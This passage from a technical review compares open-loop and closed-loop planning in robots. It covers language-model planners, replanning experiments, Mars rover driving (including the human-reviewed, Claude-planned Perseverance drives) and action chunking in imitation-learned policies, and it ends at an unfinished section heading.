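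In robots with separate layers for planning and movement, designers can reduce waiting by calling the slow planner rarely. *GT-VLA* (2026) plans once per task and calls the large model for guidance once per skill, while smaller local models respond to new images in tens of milliseconds. *Long-Horizon Manipulation via Trace-Conditioned VLA Planning* (2026) calls its planner once for every 100 steps of the policy that moves the arm. But with fewer calls, the robot acts for longer before the planner can revise the choice of task.

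### Rewriting only the part that failed

A planner can also keep observing but use less computation for each correction. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) does this in two ways. First, about 250 lines of ordinary code check an action's preconditions before it starts. The code keeps track of where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, and which objects are open or switched on. It allows "pick" only if the robot has found the object and its hand is empty, and allows putting something into a container only if the container is open. The check needs no model call. On a small computer of the kind robots carry, it took a median of 0.008 milliseconds per plan, while a model call took several seconds.

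This check catches mistakes in the plan but not failures during execution, because the code works out what should be true from the expected effects of earlier actions, not from a camera. In the kitchen, it could reject a plan that pours before lifting the kettle, but it wouldn't detect the cup slipping out of the gripper.

Once a failed step is detected, SAGE identifies the sub-goal it belonged to and prompts the model to rewrite the rest of that sub-goal, leaving completed steps and later sub-goals unchanged. Bui and colleagues caused one failure in each simulated household task. All the methods they compared recovered every time, but SAGE needed 1.18 model calls on average, against 2.87 to 3.71 for planners that rewrote the whole plan.

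The saving applies only to recovery, and overall SAGE used about seven times as many tokens as a planner that wrote a single plan in one call. The saving also depends on the later sub-goals still making sense, which they do if the cup has fallen to the floor but not if it has broken. All the failures took place in simulation, so we can learn little from the call counts about how a physical robot would detect a failure.

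### Checking a plan before anything moves

SAGE can check a whole plan in advance because, as with any fixed sequence, the whole plan exists before the robot moves. Engineers can simulate the sequence, look for collisions, ask a colleague to review it and refuse to send it. If they approve it and the robot carries it out exactly, the robot makes only movements they have approved. A plan that branches on one yes-or-no observation after each of 20 steps has more than a million possible runs, too many to review one by one. Engineers can sometimes prove that every branch stays within a limit, but that requires a model of everything the robot might observe.

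Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used advance checking to try out a new kind of planner on the Perseverance rover. They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, plan two of the rover's drives, on 8 and 10 December 2025. According to NASA, these were the first drives on another world planned by AI. Human drivers normally study the terrain and set a series of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up its next instructions.

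For these drives, Claude received high-resolution images from an orbiting camera, ground-slope data, and information the engineers had collected over years of driving. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and joined ten-metre segments into a route. It then criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format NASA developed for earlier rovers. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes these steps.

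The engineers ran the commands through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, including the rover's predicted positions. They also reviewed the route and made minor changes. Ground-level images that Claude hadn't seen gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on both sides of one narrow corridor, and the drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had. NASA writes that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", which describes Claude's draft better than the version sent to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 m on the first day and 246 m on the second.

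The rover still chose its own path between waypoints, using its AutoNav system to steer around obstacles. NASA's animation of data from the second drive shows the alternative paths the rover evaluated as it moved. On NASA's map, the actual route follows the planned one closely but not exactly. The waypoints were open loop because Claude could not change them during the drive, while the path between them was closed loop. The engineers had therefore approved a route in advance, but not the exact path the wheels would take.

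Two successful drives show that the procedure can work, but not how often Claude's routes would fail or whether they are better than a human driver's. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect the method to halve planning time. The review was useful because the engineers had good images and a detailed model of the rover. It also helped that rocks and sand ripples rarely move between the review and the drive, whereas a plan for a kitchen can be out of date as soon as somebody opens a cupboard.

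### Radio delay and poor sensors

A radio signal takes 8 to 42 minutes to travel to Mars and back. If a driver on Earth had to approve every 60 cm of a drive, the delay alone would keep the rover below 4.5 m/h at the shortest distance and below 1 m/h at the longest. On the Moon the delay is short enough for direct control, and Soviet drivers steered the Lunokhod rovers over more than 40 km of its surface in the 1970s. The delay to Mars gives people on Earth a strong reason to send long plans, but it doesn't stop the rover from responding to what it sees.

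In April 2022, Perseverance's drivers planned for several days without knowing where the rover was, because the data from one drive arrived too late for the next day's planning (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023, *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*). They sent the previous list of waypoints again with new ones at the end, and the rover, which had stored its place in the list, continued from there. It covered 699.9 m in three sols and avoided obstacles by itself.

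The rover could not yet check its position against an orbital map, so its uncertainty about where it was grew as it drove. On an earlier multi-day drive, the planned route passed between two crater rims the drivers had marked as forbidden. After about 470 m, the rover could no longer find a path that was certain to avoid the forbidden areas, and it stopped, as the drivers had expected. They could extend a plan without new data because the rover used closed-loop control to avoid obstacles and stopped when its position became too uncertain.

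Planning on Earth also means setting a schedule before anyone knows how long each activity will take. A fixed schedule saves computing on the rover but can waste time and energy. Since late 2023, Perseverance has had software that makes some of these scheduling decisions on the spot. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) describe how it reduces this waste in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, and Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10%.

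A robot may also lack a sensor that can detect what matters. Opportunity's wide-angle hazard cameras couldn't make out features in the fine sand 4 m ahead, so engineers switched its terrain analysis to cameras with a narrower view. Perseverance has much better image processing, but its navigation cameras don't work well with the Sun in view. In Rankin and colleagues' table of 24 drives, the height of the Sun set the time limit for 8. When they can't see well, Mars rovers usually park. A robot could instead carry on with its old plan, as the sensorless tray does, but only if the effects of its actions are predictable enough.

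### Motion that people can predict

A robot that adapts its path may end up somewhere its operators didn't expect. This was a problem for Spirit and Opportunity at the end of long drives. Scientists often wanted to use the rover's arm the next day, but no camera could see the ground under the rover where the arm would unfold. The rover therefore had to photograph that ground from 0.5 to 3 m away and then drive onto it in a known direction. Nobody could predict where an AutoNav drive would end, so the drivers couldn't tell in advance whether this last stretch would be safe.

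Their answer was the "guarded arc". The rover turned to a set heading, examined the ground ahead and made a fixed movement only if the ground looked safe. On Spirit's 147th sol, this check kept the rover from driving into a rock. The check could cancel the movement but not redirect it, so the drivers knew where the rover would go if it moved.

A fixed path can also help people who work beside a robot arm. If observations can only stop the arm, someone who knows its usual path also knows where it might move next. If observations can redirect it, that person has to anticipate what the robot will detect and how it will respond. Predictability protects people only if they know the path and can stay out of it, because an arm on a fixed path can still hit someone standing in the way.

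### What faster computers change

On level ground on Mars, driving blind has lost most of its speed advantage. Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity paused for about 120 seconds at each step of an AutoNav drive. Perseverance has a second computer and a special chip for processing images, and usually pauses only to steer. The speed formula for visual odometry shows how much shorter looks can help. With 60 cm between looks, cutting each look from 200 seconds to 2 would raise the average speed from 10 m/h to about 111 m/h. Rankin and colleagues report that Perseverance's speed in autonomous driving is now limited by its wheel motors, not its cameras or computer. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026), the rover has used AutoNav for more than 90% of its distance, compared with about 5% for Spirit and Opportunity.

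Learned policies for robot arms are getting faster too. *REKI* (2026) reports that several took 118 to 139 milliseconds to predict a short sequence of actions, and that compiling the software made most policies two to seven times faster by removing much of the time the graphics processor spends waiting.

For language-model planners the trend is less certain, because designers can use faster computers to run larger models or longer reasoning. Calls averaged about 1.5 seconds in CLARO and 26.6 seconds in Du and colleagues' system, both from October 2026. Cheaper tokens lower the bill for repeated calls, but the model still has to process a longer history at each step. Some services store the repeated part of the prompt between calls, which makes the history cheaper to process, but the robot still waits for each new answer.

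Checking a plan in advance takes less time on faster computers, but it is still necessary. Engineers can simulate a fixed plan in more detail or under many different conditions. They can also simulate more branches of a plan that depends on observations, but each additional yes-or-no observation doubles the number of combinations. A simulator that has to try every combination can therefore handle only about ten more observations if it becomes a thousand times faster.

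Faster computers don't shorten the radio delay between Earth and a rover. A better processor lets the rover check its surroundings more often on its own, but people on Earth still see a mistake only after the signal arrives, and any correction they send takes just as long to get back.

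## Language-model planners: one full plan or repeated replanning

A call to a language model can take half a minute, so a designer who adds replanning needs to know what the extra calls achieve. That depends largely on the kind of mistake, because the agent replans after some mistakes but doesn't notice others.

### Where errors enter an open-loop plan

In the open-loop version, the model receives a single prompt with the instruction, a description of the scene and the actions the robot can perform. It writes a list of steps, and a program passes them one by one to a controller. In Wang and colleagues' tabletop system, the prompt also lists the coordinates of every object, because the models they tested couldn't estimate positions well enough from images. A typical step places the red box at x = 0.51 and y = 0.02. A motion planner then works out an arm movement for each step and rejects any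 movement that would cause a collision.

A wrong plan, a failed movement or a change in the scene can disrupt this process. The plan may be wrong because the scene description leaves out a hidden object, or because the model puts the steps in the wrong order, chooses an occupied spot or writes a step the software can't read.

Some of these errors are easier to notice than others. If the plan puts two boxes in the same spot, the motion planner finds a collision and the step fails, but if it puts the boxes down in the wrong order, every movement succeeds and the finished table may look right. An open-loop robot doesn't respond to either error. *RePlan-Bot* (2026) describes an agent without high-level replanning whose task was to chill a tomato and put it in a microwave. The agent kept pushing the tomato against the closed door.

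### Ways of closing the loop

In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) tested several kinds of text feedback. After each step, a success detector adds a line about whether the step worked, and an object recogniser lists what is in view. In simulation, a third source lists the sub-goals the robot has achieved so far. The language model reads the growing text and writes the next step. It can also ask questions about the scene, which a person answered in these experiments.

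Success reports and object lists help with different errors. On a real tabletop, Huang and colleagues added random errors of a few millimetres to the robot arm's movements and ran two tasks ten times each. A planner that received an object list only at the start completed 20% of the runs. This rose to 45% when the list was updated after every step, 40% with success reports alone, and 90% with both. Plans left out objects that were hidden at the start if the list wasn't updated, and the robot didn't retry failed grasps if the planner received no success reports.

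In an office kitchen, SayCan, which receives no reports on whether its steps succeeded, completed 30.8% of its tasks. A version that received both success reports and object descriptions completed 60.4%. The experimenters made some steps fail on purpose, and people supplied the object descriptions, so the result shows how much accurate feedback helps but not how well a robot would do with its own perception. Feedback also caused new failures. Some came from false reports of success or failure, and in some runs the model ignored the feedback and proposed steps with objects that weren't there.

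*CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gives the model the reason a step failed, which a success report omits. When an action's preconditions don't hold, for example because the robot has no free hand, the software adds an error message to the prompt and the model proposes a corrective action. Raman and colleagues compared three messages: one that reported only the failure, one that named the action and the object, and one that named the violated precondition.

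In VirtualHome, a simulated household, 73% of the plans from an open-loop planner were executable. The least detailed feedback raised this to 97.6%, and the most detailed to 98.3%. The extra detail mainly reduced the average number of corrections, from 1.08 to 0.72. But human judges rated only 38% of the open-loop plans correct, and feedback raised this to just 41–43%. A better way of matching the model's wording to the robot's actions raised it further, to 49%. SayCan, with a perfect check of what the robot could do at each step, wrote only executable plans, but the judges rated just 29% of them correct. Feedback about preconditions keeps a robot from attempting impossible actions, but the robot can still carry out every step of a plan that doesn't accomplish the task or that was unsafe from the start.

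In Sun and colleagues' AdaPlanner, a language model writes the plan as a Python program divided into sub-goals. Each sub-goal ends with an assertion, a line of code that tests whether the sub-goal has been achieved, such as whether the agent is holding the lettuce. While the assertions hold, the model keeps the plan's structure and only fills in details, such as which object in view is the lettuce (in-plan refinement). If one fails, the model receives the agent's location, what the agent is holding and its last three interactions, and revises the whole plan (out-of-plan refinement).

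In one example, the agent tries to clean the lettuce without going to a sink. The revised plan adds a trip to the sink, and the program resumes at the third step, so the agent doesn't search for the lettuce again. The weak point is that the same model writes both the plan and its tests, so the program never checks a condition that the model overlooks.

*CLEA* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate model, the critic, to check each action before the robot takes it. The critic receives the current camera image, a summary of what has happened so far and the proposed action. If it rejects the action, it gives a reason, and the planner writes a new sub-goal with new steps. The critic can stop the robot before it reaches into a closed refrigerator, whereas a success report comes only after the attempt has failed.

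In 12 trials with two robots in a real kitchen, the critic raised 18 objections. Eight concerned actions based on outdated assumptions about the scene, and six concerned actions that were no longer needed or already done. The other four concerned badly formatted actions and unworkable plans. The critic also sometimes stopped valid plans or missed errors, and these mistakes accounted for 8 of the 20 problems that Lei and colleagues classified.

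Lei and colleagues report a 67.3% improvement in success rate over a baseline they call open loop. However, that baseline could replan once after an error, so it is closed-loop by Wang and colleagues' definition. The comparison therefore shows the value of memory and more frequent checks, not the full difference between replanning and never replanning.

### The same tasks with and without replanning

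Wang and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate the effect of replanning. A robot arm sorted objects in four tabletop scenes. In the first two, it packed boxes or household objects into a basket. In the third, it put fruit on a plate and everything else in the basket, and in the fourth, it made a fruit salad for someone who dislikes sour fruit. Each scene also had ordering rules, such as putting the blue box in after the red and brown ones. Three models, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, planned for each scene from 50 random starting arrangements. From each arrangement, the closed-loop planners began with the same plan as the open-loop planner, so they could differ from it only after that initial plan.

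Wang and colleagues counted a run as reaching the goal if every object ended up in the right place, and as completing the task if the robot also followed the ordering rules. In all 12 combinations of four scenes and three models, a planner that could write one new plan after a failed action reached the goal more often than the open-loop planner, by an average of 21.7 percentage points. Seven of the differences were statistically significant.

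Replanning didn't improve compliance with the ordering rules. The closed-loop planner did better in one comparison and worse in three, but none of the differences was significant. With GPT-4.1-mini in the third scene, replanning raised the share of runs that reached the goal from 69% to 96%, but the share that completed the task only from 8% to 9%. Wang and colleagues point out that this planner could replan only once. It probably also missed ordering errors because a failed step triggered replanning, and putting a box in too early doesn't make a step fail.

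They also varied how often the planner wrote a new plan. Averaging their published results over the 12 comparisons gives these completion rates:

| When the planner wrote a new plan | Average task completion |
|---|---|
| Never | 25% |
| After a failed action | 40% |
| After half the task's actions, or after a failure | 50% |
| After every two actions, or after a failure | 55% |

Replanning every two actions gave the highest completion rate in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but only two of those results were significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that replanning more often brings no meaningful benefit. The averages suggest this is too pessimistic. With 50 runs per planner, two rates near 50% must differ by about 20 percentage points for the difference to be significant, so the experiment could easily miss a useful gain in any one scene.

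There is also a reason to discount the averages, because the experiment can't separate the benefit of looking sooner from the benefit of having more attempts. Wang and colleagues limited the number of calls to the model, but allowed more calls for planners with shorter horizons. For a task of 14 actions, the limit was 14 calls when replanning every two actions, four when replanning halfway, and two when replanning only after a failure.

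### Showing the planner its previous plan

In all of these runs, the replanning prompt included the previous plan and a record of which steps had worked. Giving a planner an earlier solution to start from is known as warm-starting. Wang and colleagues repeated the runs that used the two shorter horizons, this time without warm-starting, which produced 24 comparisons. Warm-starting gave a higher completion rate in 21 of them, by an average of 28.2 percentage points, and 13 of these differences were significant. Across all the comparisons, the average gain was about 24 points.

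Some planners failed completely without warm-starting, which means including the previous plan in the prompt. When Llama replanned every two actions in the third scene, it completed 59% of the runs with warm-starting and none without it. Wang and colleagues explain that without the previous plan, each call is an independent attempt at the problem, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each call, as it is for the steps of a long task.

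The prompt without warm-starting left out both the old plan and the record of successes and failures, so either could account for the gain. In *From Failures to Supervision*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a planner on simulated household tasks and removed its memory of the last five steps, including what it had observed and whether each action had worked. Success fell from 67% to zero, even though the planner still had the current image and a map of the scene. When they kept this memory but removed the map and other stored information about the scene, success fell only to 52%. A camera image can show that a cupboard is closed, but not that the robot has just tried to open it and failed.

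### How a new plan can be worse than the old one

In the easiest of Wang and colleagues' scenes, Llama did much worse when it replanned frequently. It reached the goal in 96% of runs when it replanned only after a failure, but in only 33% when it replanned every two actions, compared with 86% for the open-loop planner. The final order of the boxes was correct slightly more often than before, so the new mistakes must have been mainly in where to put them. A model that writes a complete new plan rewrites every remaining line, including those that were already right.

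A simple calculation shows when rewriting does more harm than good. Suppose each rewrite corrects a wrong plan with probability f and spoils a correct one with probability b. If the plan was correct with probability c before the rewrite, the probability afterwards is

c(1 − b) + (1 − c)f.

This is higher than c only if c is below f/(f + b). For a model that corrects one wrong plan in ten and spoils one correct plan in twenty, the limit is two-thirds. If its first plan is correct 80% of the time, seven rewrites reduce that to 71%.

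Warm-starting tends to reduce both probabilities, because the model sticks more closely to what it wrote before. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, planners that saw their previous plan introduced new ordering mistakes at a lower rate in 21 of 24 comparisons, but in 16 they also corrected existing mistakes at a lower rate. This trade-off helps if the first plan is usually right. But GPT-4.1-mini's first plans for the third scene broke the rules 90% of the time, and when it replanned every two actions, it completed 18% of the runs with the previous plan in the prompt and 33% without it.

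Wang and colleagues write that they kept their scenes static because planners that replan often have a natural advantage in a changing scene, which would have obscured the effect on the models' reasoning. To estimate how large that advantage can be, the previous example can be extended to a changing room. Suppose that before each rewrite there is a 10% chance that something in the room makes a correct plan wrong. After seven such intervals, an unrevised plan is still correct in 38% of runs, while the error-prone model that rewrites its plan each time has a correct one in 48%. Rewriting now helps this model, even though it did harm in the static room and the model is no better at planning.

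Constant replanning can also make an agent keep changing direction. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B search for a target in a partly hidden network of nodes and play Crafter, a survival game. They varied only the number of actions between plans. In both settings, agents that planned at moderate intervals did better than those that planned before every action or never planned. In the network, the agent that planned before every move backtracked most. Delay can't explain these results, because both environments pause while the model works. Nor can a difference in observations, because every agent received a new one before each action.

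Paglieri and colleagues describe the harm from this instability as proportional to the planning frequency times one minus the average plan quality. Frequent planning should then do little harm if the plans are good, and *PilotRL* (2025) offers some support for this. Researchers trained a smaller Llama model to plan and tested it in BabyAI, a simulated grid world. The model did best when it made a new plan at every step. Updating the plan only every five steps reduced success by about 15% and led to longer routes.

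A new plan isn't necessarily worse because it looks less like a human's. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared plans for website tasks before and after replanning. Perfect matches with human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, but the agents completed more of their sub-goals, apparently because the new plans reflected what the agents had found on the site.

### Stronger models and changing scenes

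Wang and colleagues tested small models from 2025. *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap with GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, which writes short control programs for a simulated arm. The system completed 3.5% of 57 tasks when the model wrote one program for the whole run, and 35.1% when it wrote a new program every 50 time steps, or about ten per run. Both versions read the positions of the joints and objects at every time step, so even the single program was closed loop with respect to those positions, and only its logic was fixed.

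Correcting errors probably accounts for only part of the tenfold difference. The published prompt calls for a program that handles only the next phase of the task, and its three examples each cover a single phase, such as closing the gripper. That suits a model with ten turns better than one that must cover the whole task at once. Some of the gain may therefore come from dividing the task into parts. The arm also lacked a motion planner, which in Wang and colleagues' experiment turned simple steps into reliable movements.

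Failed grasps give more direct evidence of correction. Of 75 closed-loop runs in which the arm had to pick up and place an object, 55 included a failed grasp. In 15 of those 55 (27%), the arm later lifted the object, typically three rewrites after the miss. In the other 40 it never did, and repeated near misses could use up all the available time. The simulator supplied exact object positions, which a real robot would have to estimate, and paused for a median of 18.8 seconds per rewrite. Naouali and colleagues ran each task only once in the main comparison.

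In tests with deliberate disturbances, the gap between a fixed plan and replanning can depend largely on how often the experimenters cause a failure. In *AEROS* (2026), a fixed plan succeeded in 70 of 100 trials and replanning after every step succeeded in all 100. The experimenters had set one alignment step to fail 30% of the time, which is about how often the fixed plan failed, so a different setting would probably have produced a different gap. The result does show that replanning can reliably repair this particular failure, with 0.7 extra steps per trial.

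Yuan and colleagues tested stronger models in simulated scenes that changed during the task. Usually twice per run, software opened or closed a container, switched an appliance on or off, or made an action fail. Each model chose one action at a time, using the current image, a map and its recent history. The researchers counted a recovery if the agent got back on track soon after an invalid action and then completed the task.

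| Planner | Tasks completed | Recovery after an invalid action | Repeated invalid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 36% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43% | 42% | 47% |
| Small model trained on recoveries | 76% | 69% | 16% |

The test had only 21 tasks, so the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 is just two tasks. Every planner received feedback, so the results don't measure how much observation helped. They do show that a large model can repeat an action that has just failed, even when it receives a new image and a failure report after every action.

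The small model in the last row, which has about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), completed 33% of the tasks before extra training. Training on runs without added disturbances raised this to 48%, and further training on successful recoveries raised it to 76%. Planners seem able to learn recovery separately from writing a good first plan.

### Choosing the moment to replan

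Replanning at a fixed interval is easy to implement, but the agent replans unnecessarily when nothing has changed and too late when something has. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) lists the choice of when to replan as an open problem. It recommends measuring reaction delay, wasted actions and how often people have to intervene, as well as the success rate.

One approach is to measure how out of date the plan is. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) describes an agent that stores a snapshot of the scene with each plan. A score combines the time since the snapshot, the agent's own movement, changes in objects and changes in hazards such as fire. When the score reaches a threshold, the agent discards the plan and calls the model for a new one. Another approach is to account for the resources each call uses, which increase as the history in the prompt grows. The controller in *When Replanning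 Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) chooses at each opportunity whether to replan, and limits the length of the prompt and the time allowed for the call.

A model can also learn when to plan. Paglieri and colleagues first instructed models to plan only when necessary, but the models tended to plan either every time or never. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples with plans at varying intervals, followed by practice in Crafter with a penalty for long plans. It slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter model without this training while producing 85% fewer tokens.

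When the agent replans, rewriting only part of the plan can save model calls, as it did in SAGE. *SDA-PLANNER* (2025) gives another reason not to start from scratch: the robot can't undo some of the actions it has already taken. If the kitchen robot has already poured the water, a new plan that starts with an empty cup no longer fits the scene.

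## Why learned robot policies execute short action sequences without looking

A task planner chooses steps that last several seconds, while the learned policy that moves the arm has to supply new movement targets ten or more times a second. Most learned policies carry out a short sequence of actions from each camera image before using a new one. This often raises their success rate, even in simulations where computing takes no time. Researchers disagree about why, and the answer affects whether designers could let a robot look more often without making it worse at its task.

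### From demonstrations to action chunks

Most of these policies are trained by imitation learning. A person steers the robot through a task, usually dozens or hundreds of times, while software records the camera images and the commands. A neural network then learns to predict the commands from the images. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, the network outputs one action for each observation.

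Most recent policies predict action chunks instead. The practice in its current form goes back to two papers, *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), which introduced a method called ACT, and *Diffusion Policy* (2023). The settings that Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, used for a simulated furniture robot are typical:

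1. The policy receives the two most recent frames from each camera.
2. It predicts the next 15 actions, which cover 1.5 seconds of movement.
3. The robot carries out the first several, for example six, without using any new images.
4. The robot discards the remaining nine, and the policy predicts 15 more actions from the latest frames.

Here the policy predicts 15 actions (its prediction horizon) and executes six of them (its execution horizon) before replanning. The number of frames it receives is its context length. *Diffusion Policy* presents executing only some of the predicted actions as a compromise: executing several in a row keeps the motion consistent, and replanning after them lets the robot react to surprises.

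Only the camera loop is open during a chunk. In ACT, each action is a set of target joint positions, and the low-level controllers keep correcting the joint angles to match them.

A robot can also predict chunks and still use each new image. In one version of ACT, the policy predicts a new chunk at every step, so several overlapping chunks each contain an action for the current moment. The robot executes a weighted average of these actions, with weights e^(−mi), where i = 0 for the oldest prediction and m sets how quickly the weights fall for newer predictions. New images then change the motion gradually instead of causing a jerk at the start of each chunk.

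### Success peaks at a middling horizon

A policy's success rate usually rises with its execution horizon, peaks, and then falls. *Unpacking the Individual Components of Diffusion Policy* (2024) reports that executing action sequences improves performance by 10–20% on most tasks. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) report larger gains. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, success rose from 68.9% with one action per look to 89.2% with action sequences. On ten other Libero tasks, it rose from 19.8% to 88.7%.

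The fall at long horizons happens because the robot is acting on old information. The rise is harder to explain. Computing delay can't account for it in simulation, because a simulator pauses until the next prediction is ready. On a physical robot, chunks keep the arm moving while the computer works on the next prediction, but delay isn't always a problem there either. ACT needs about 0.01 seconds to predict a chunk and moves the arm 50 times a second, so it has time for a new prediction at every step.

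Extra observations never make the best possible policy perform worse, so a policy that does worse when it observes more often must be using its observations badly. The competing explanations differ on what goes wrong.

### Compounding error

Behavioural cloning teaches a policy what to do in the states that the demonstrators visited. During a run, a small mistake can take the robot into a state that no demonstration covers, where the next prediction is less reliable and the next mistake may be larger. This is called compounding error. The ACT paper gives the example of threading a cable tie with two arms. An error of a few millimetres in the first grasp affects the second, mid-air grasp, and the tie can end up more than 10 mm from the loop it should enter.

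DAgger, short for data aggregation, is a standard remedy from 2011. The developers train a policy on demonstrations, let it run, and ask the demonstrator for the correct action in each state the policy reached. They add these answers to the training data, retrain the policy, and repeat. The data then include situations caused by the policy's own mistakes. However, the demonstrator has to keep supplying answers.

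The ACT paper proposes chunking as another remedy. A 400-action task requires 400 predictions if the policy looks before every action, but only 40 if it predicts ten actions at a time, so it predicts less often from situations its own mistakes created. This doesn't guarantee an improvement, because each prediction must get ten actions right, and the later ones may be harder to predict.

### When chunks stop errors from growing

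*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that chunking prevents runaway errors under certain conditions. It builds on an earlier result by Simchowitz and colleagues, who showed that for every learning method that produces a smooth policy with one action per look, there are tasks on which the robot's error grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even if small disturbances die out by themselves and the demonstrator also recovers from them. The demonstrations don't show how to respond to small deviations, so the policy may respond in the wrong direction.

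The theorem assumes that the robot is stable without the policy's feedback. Suppose the same robot makes two runs, with states x and x′ and commands u and u′. Stability means that there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that

‖xₜ − x′ₜ‖ ≤ C·ρᵗ⁻¹·‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + C·Σₖ ρᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ·‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖,

where the sum runs over the commands before step t. The effect of a different starting point or a different command therefore fades by a factor of ρ per step. It corresponds to a factor a below one in the drift equation. Robot arms often get this property from a low-level controller that pulls the arm towards each commanded position.

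The theorem also limits how sharply the policy can respond to a change in state, with a constant L. Finally, it assumes that the actions in each chunk are those the policy would take in an internal prediction of the robot's motion, and that this predicted motion is stable. The prediction doesn't have to be accurate. If the robot executes chunks of length

ℓ > log P(L, C) / log(1/ρ),

where P is a polynomial that the theorem doesn't spell out, then the squared distance between the robot's path and the demonstrator's is at most a constant times the policy's squared error in copying actions along the demonstrator's own path. The constant doesn't depend on the length of the task. If P came to 1,000, the minimum would be about 10 actions for ρ = 0.5 and about 66 for ρ = 0.9.

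Looking less often can help when a policy has learned a faulty correction. Suppose the gripper is 1 cm off its path. The low-level controller alone would halve the error at each step, but the policy's correction pushes the gripper further out by 0.7 times the error in the latest image. If the policy gets a new image at every step, the error is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 cm after one step and keeps growing by 20% per step.

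Now let the policy predict four actions at once, on the assumption that the error will halve at each step. Its faulty pushes are then 0.7, 0.35, 0.175 and 0.0875 cm, and they fade while the controller keeps pulling the gripper back. After four steps the error is 0.41 cm. The difference is dramatic after 20 steps:

| Actions per look | Error after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38 cm |
| 2 | 0.6 cm |
| 4 | 0.01 cm |

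A policy that responded correctly would still do best by looking at every step. The example also depends on the controller halving old errors. If those errors persisted, each chunk of four would multiply the error by 2.3, and no chunk length would make it shrink.

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on Tool Hang, a simulated task that requires precision. They trained a capable policy to serve as the demonstrator. It had complete information about the scene and always chose the same action in the same state, so memory could not explain any benefit from chunks. They then trained imitators on 50 or 100 of its successful runs and varied the execution horizon. Success improved greatly when the imitators executed slightly longer chunks, but fell again when the chunks became too long. Predicting a long sequence but executing only its first action helped much less.

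Chunking failed badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without a stabilising controller, as the theory would suggest. The stability assumption may also fail on robot arms. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) found few states that clearly satisfied it in 12 simulated manipulation tasks. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary networks as imitators, without the stable internal prediction that the theorem requires, so their experiments support the general idea more than the exact formula.

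### Demonstrators who remember more than the robot

Zeng and colleagues argue that action chunks mainly make up for missing memory. A human demonstrator remembers what just happened, while a typical policy receives only one or two frames.

The simplest case is a pause in the demonstrations. In a Libero task described by Lazzati and colleagues, the robot has to pull open a bottom drawer. When the gripper reached the handle, the demonstrators stopped for several steps, perhaps to make sure the grip was firm, and then pulled. The images during the pause look almost the same, so a policy that sees only one frame at a time can't tell how long the robot has been waiting.

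Suppose every demonstrator pauses for ten steps before pulling. In nine of the ten recorded frames, the next action is to keep waiting, and in the tenth it is to pull. A policy that reproduces these proportions has a 10% chance of starting to pull at each step. In 41% of runs it pulls within the first five steps, perhaps before the grip is secure, and in 12% it is still waiting after 20 steps. A policy that predicts a long chunk of actions from an image taken just before the pause can include the whole pause and the pull in that chunk.

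Roboticists call a demonstrator Markovian, or memoryless, if the choice of action depends only on the current state. Zeng and colleagues trained policies with two frames of context on demonstrations from memoryless and other demonstrators, and compared execution horizons from 1 to 15:

| Simulated task | Memoryless demonstrator | Compared with | Demonstrations of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attaching a table leg | Script | Humans, and the same script with memory | 200 |
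| Pushing a T-shaped block | Policy trained by trial and error | Humans | 300 |
| Inserting a gear | Script | Humans, plus computer-made variations | 200 |
| Four kitchen chores | Script | Humans | 581 |

On all four tasks, policies trained on human demonstrations did best at an intermediate horizon. Policies trained on memoryless demonstrators did best when they looked after every action, and their success fell as the horizon grew. Looking often helped even though none of the tasks involved sudden changes in the scene. In the table-leg task, policies that executed long chunks failed mostly because the leg missed its socket or the tabletop slid away during screwing. Policies that looked often could correct both problems.

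Humans and scripts differ in more than memory. Human movements may be less regular, for example, and in the kitchen task the policy that copied the script also received a label with the order of the chores. The script with memory provides a cleaner comparison. Zeng and colleagues added waits of up to 16 steps, repeated attempts to align the leg, and small offsets chosen at the start of each run to the memoryless table-leg script. With these changes, performance again peaked at a medium horizon.

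This shows that hidden memory alone can produce the puzzling curve, though on only one task and with habits designed to resemble human ones. The failures at short horizons also fit this explanation. Robots hovered over the table leg, repeating alignment movements without grasping it. In the kitchen, one robot approached the light switch, changed course for a knob and collided with it. An execution horizon longer than such a cycle moves the robot past the point where it would otherwise start the cycle again.

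### Why the Tool Hang result differs

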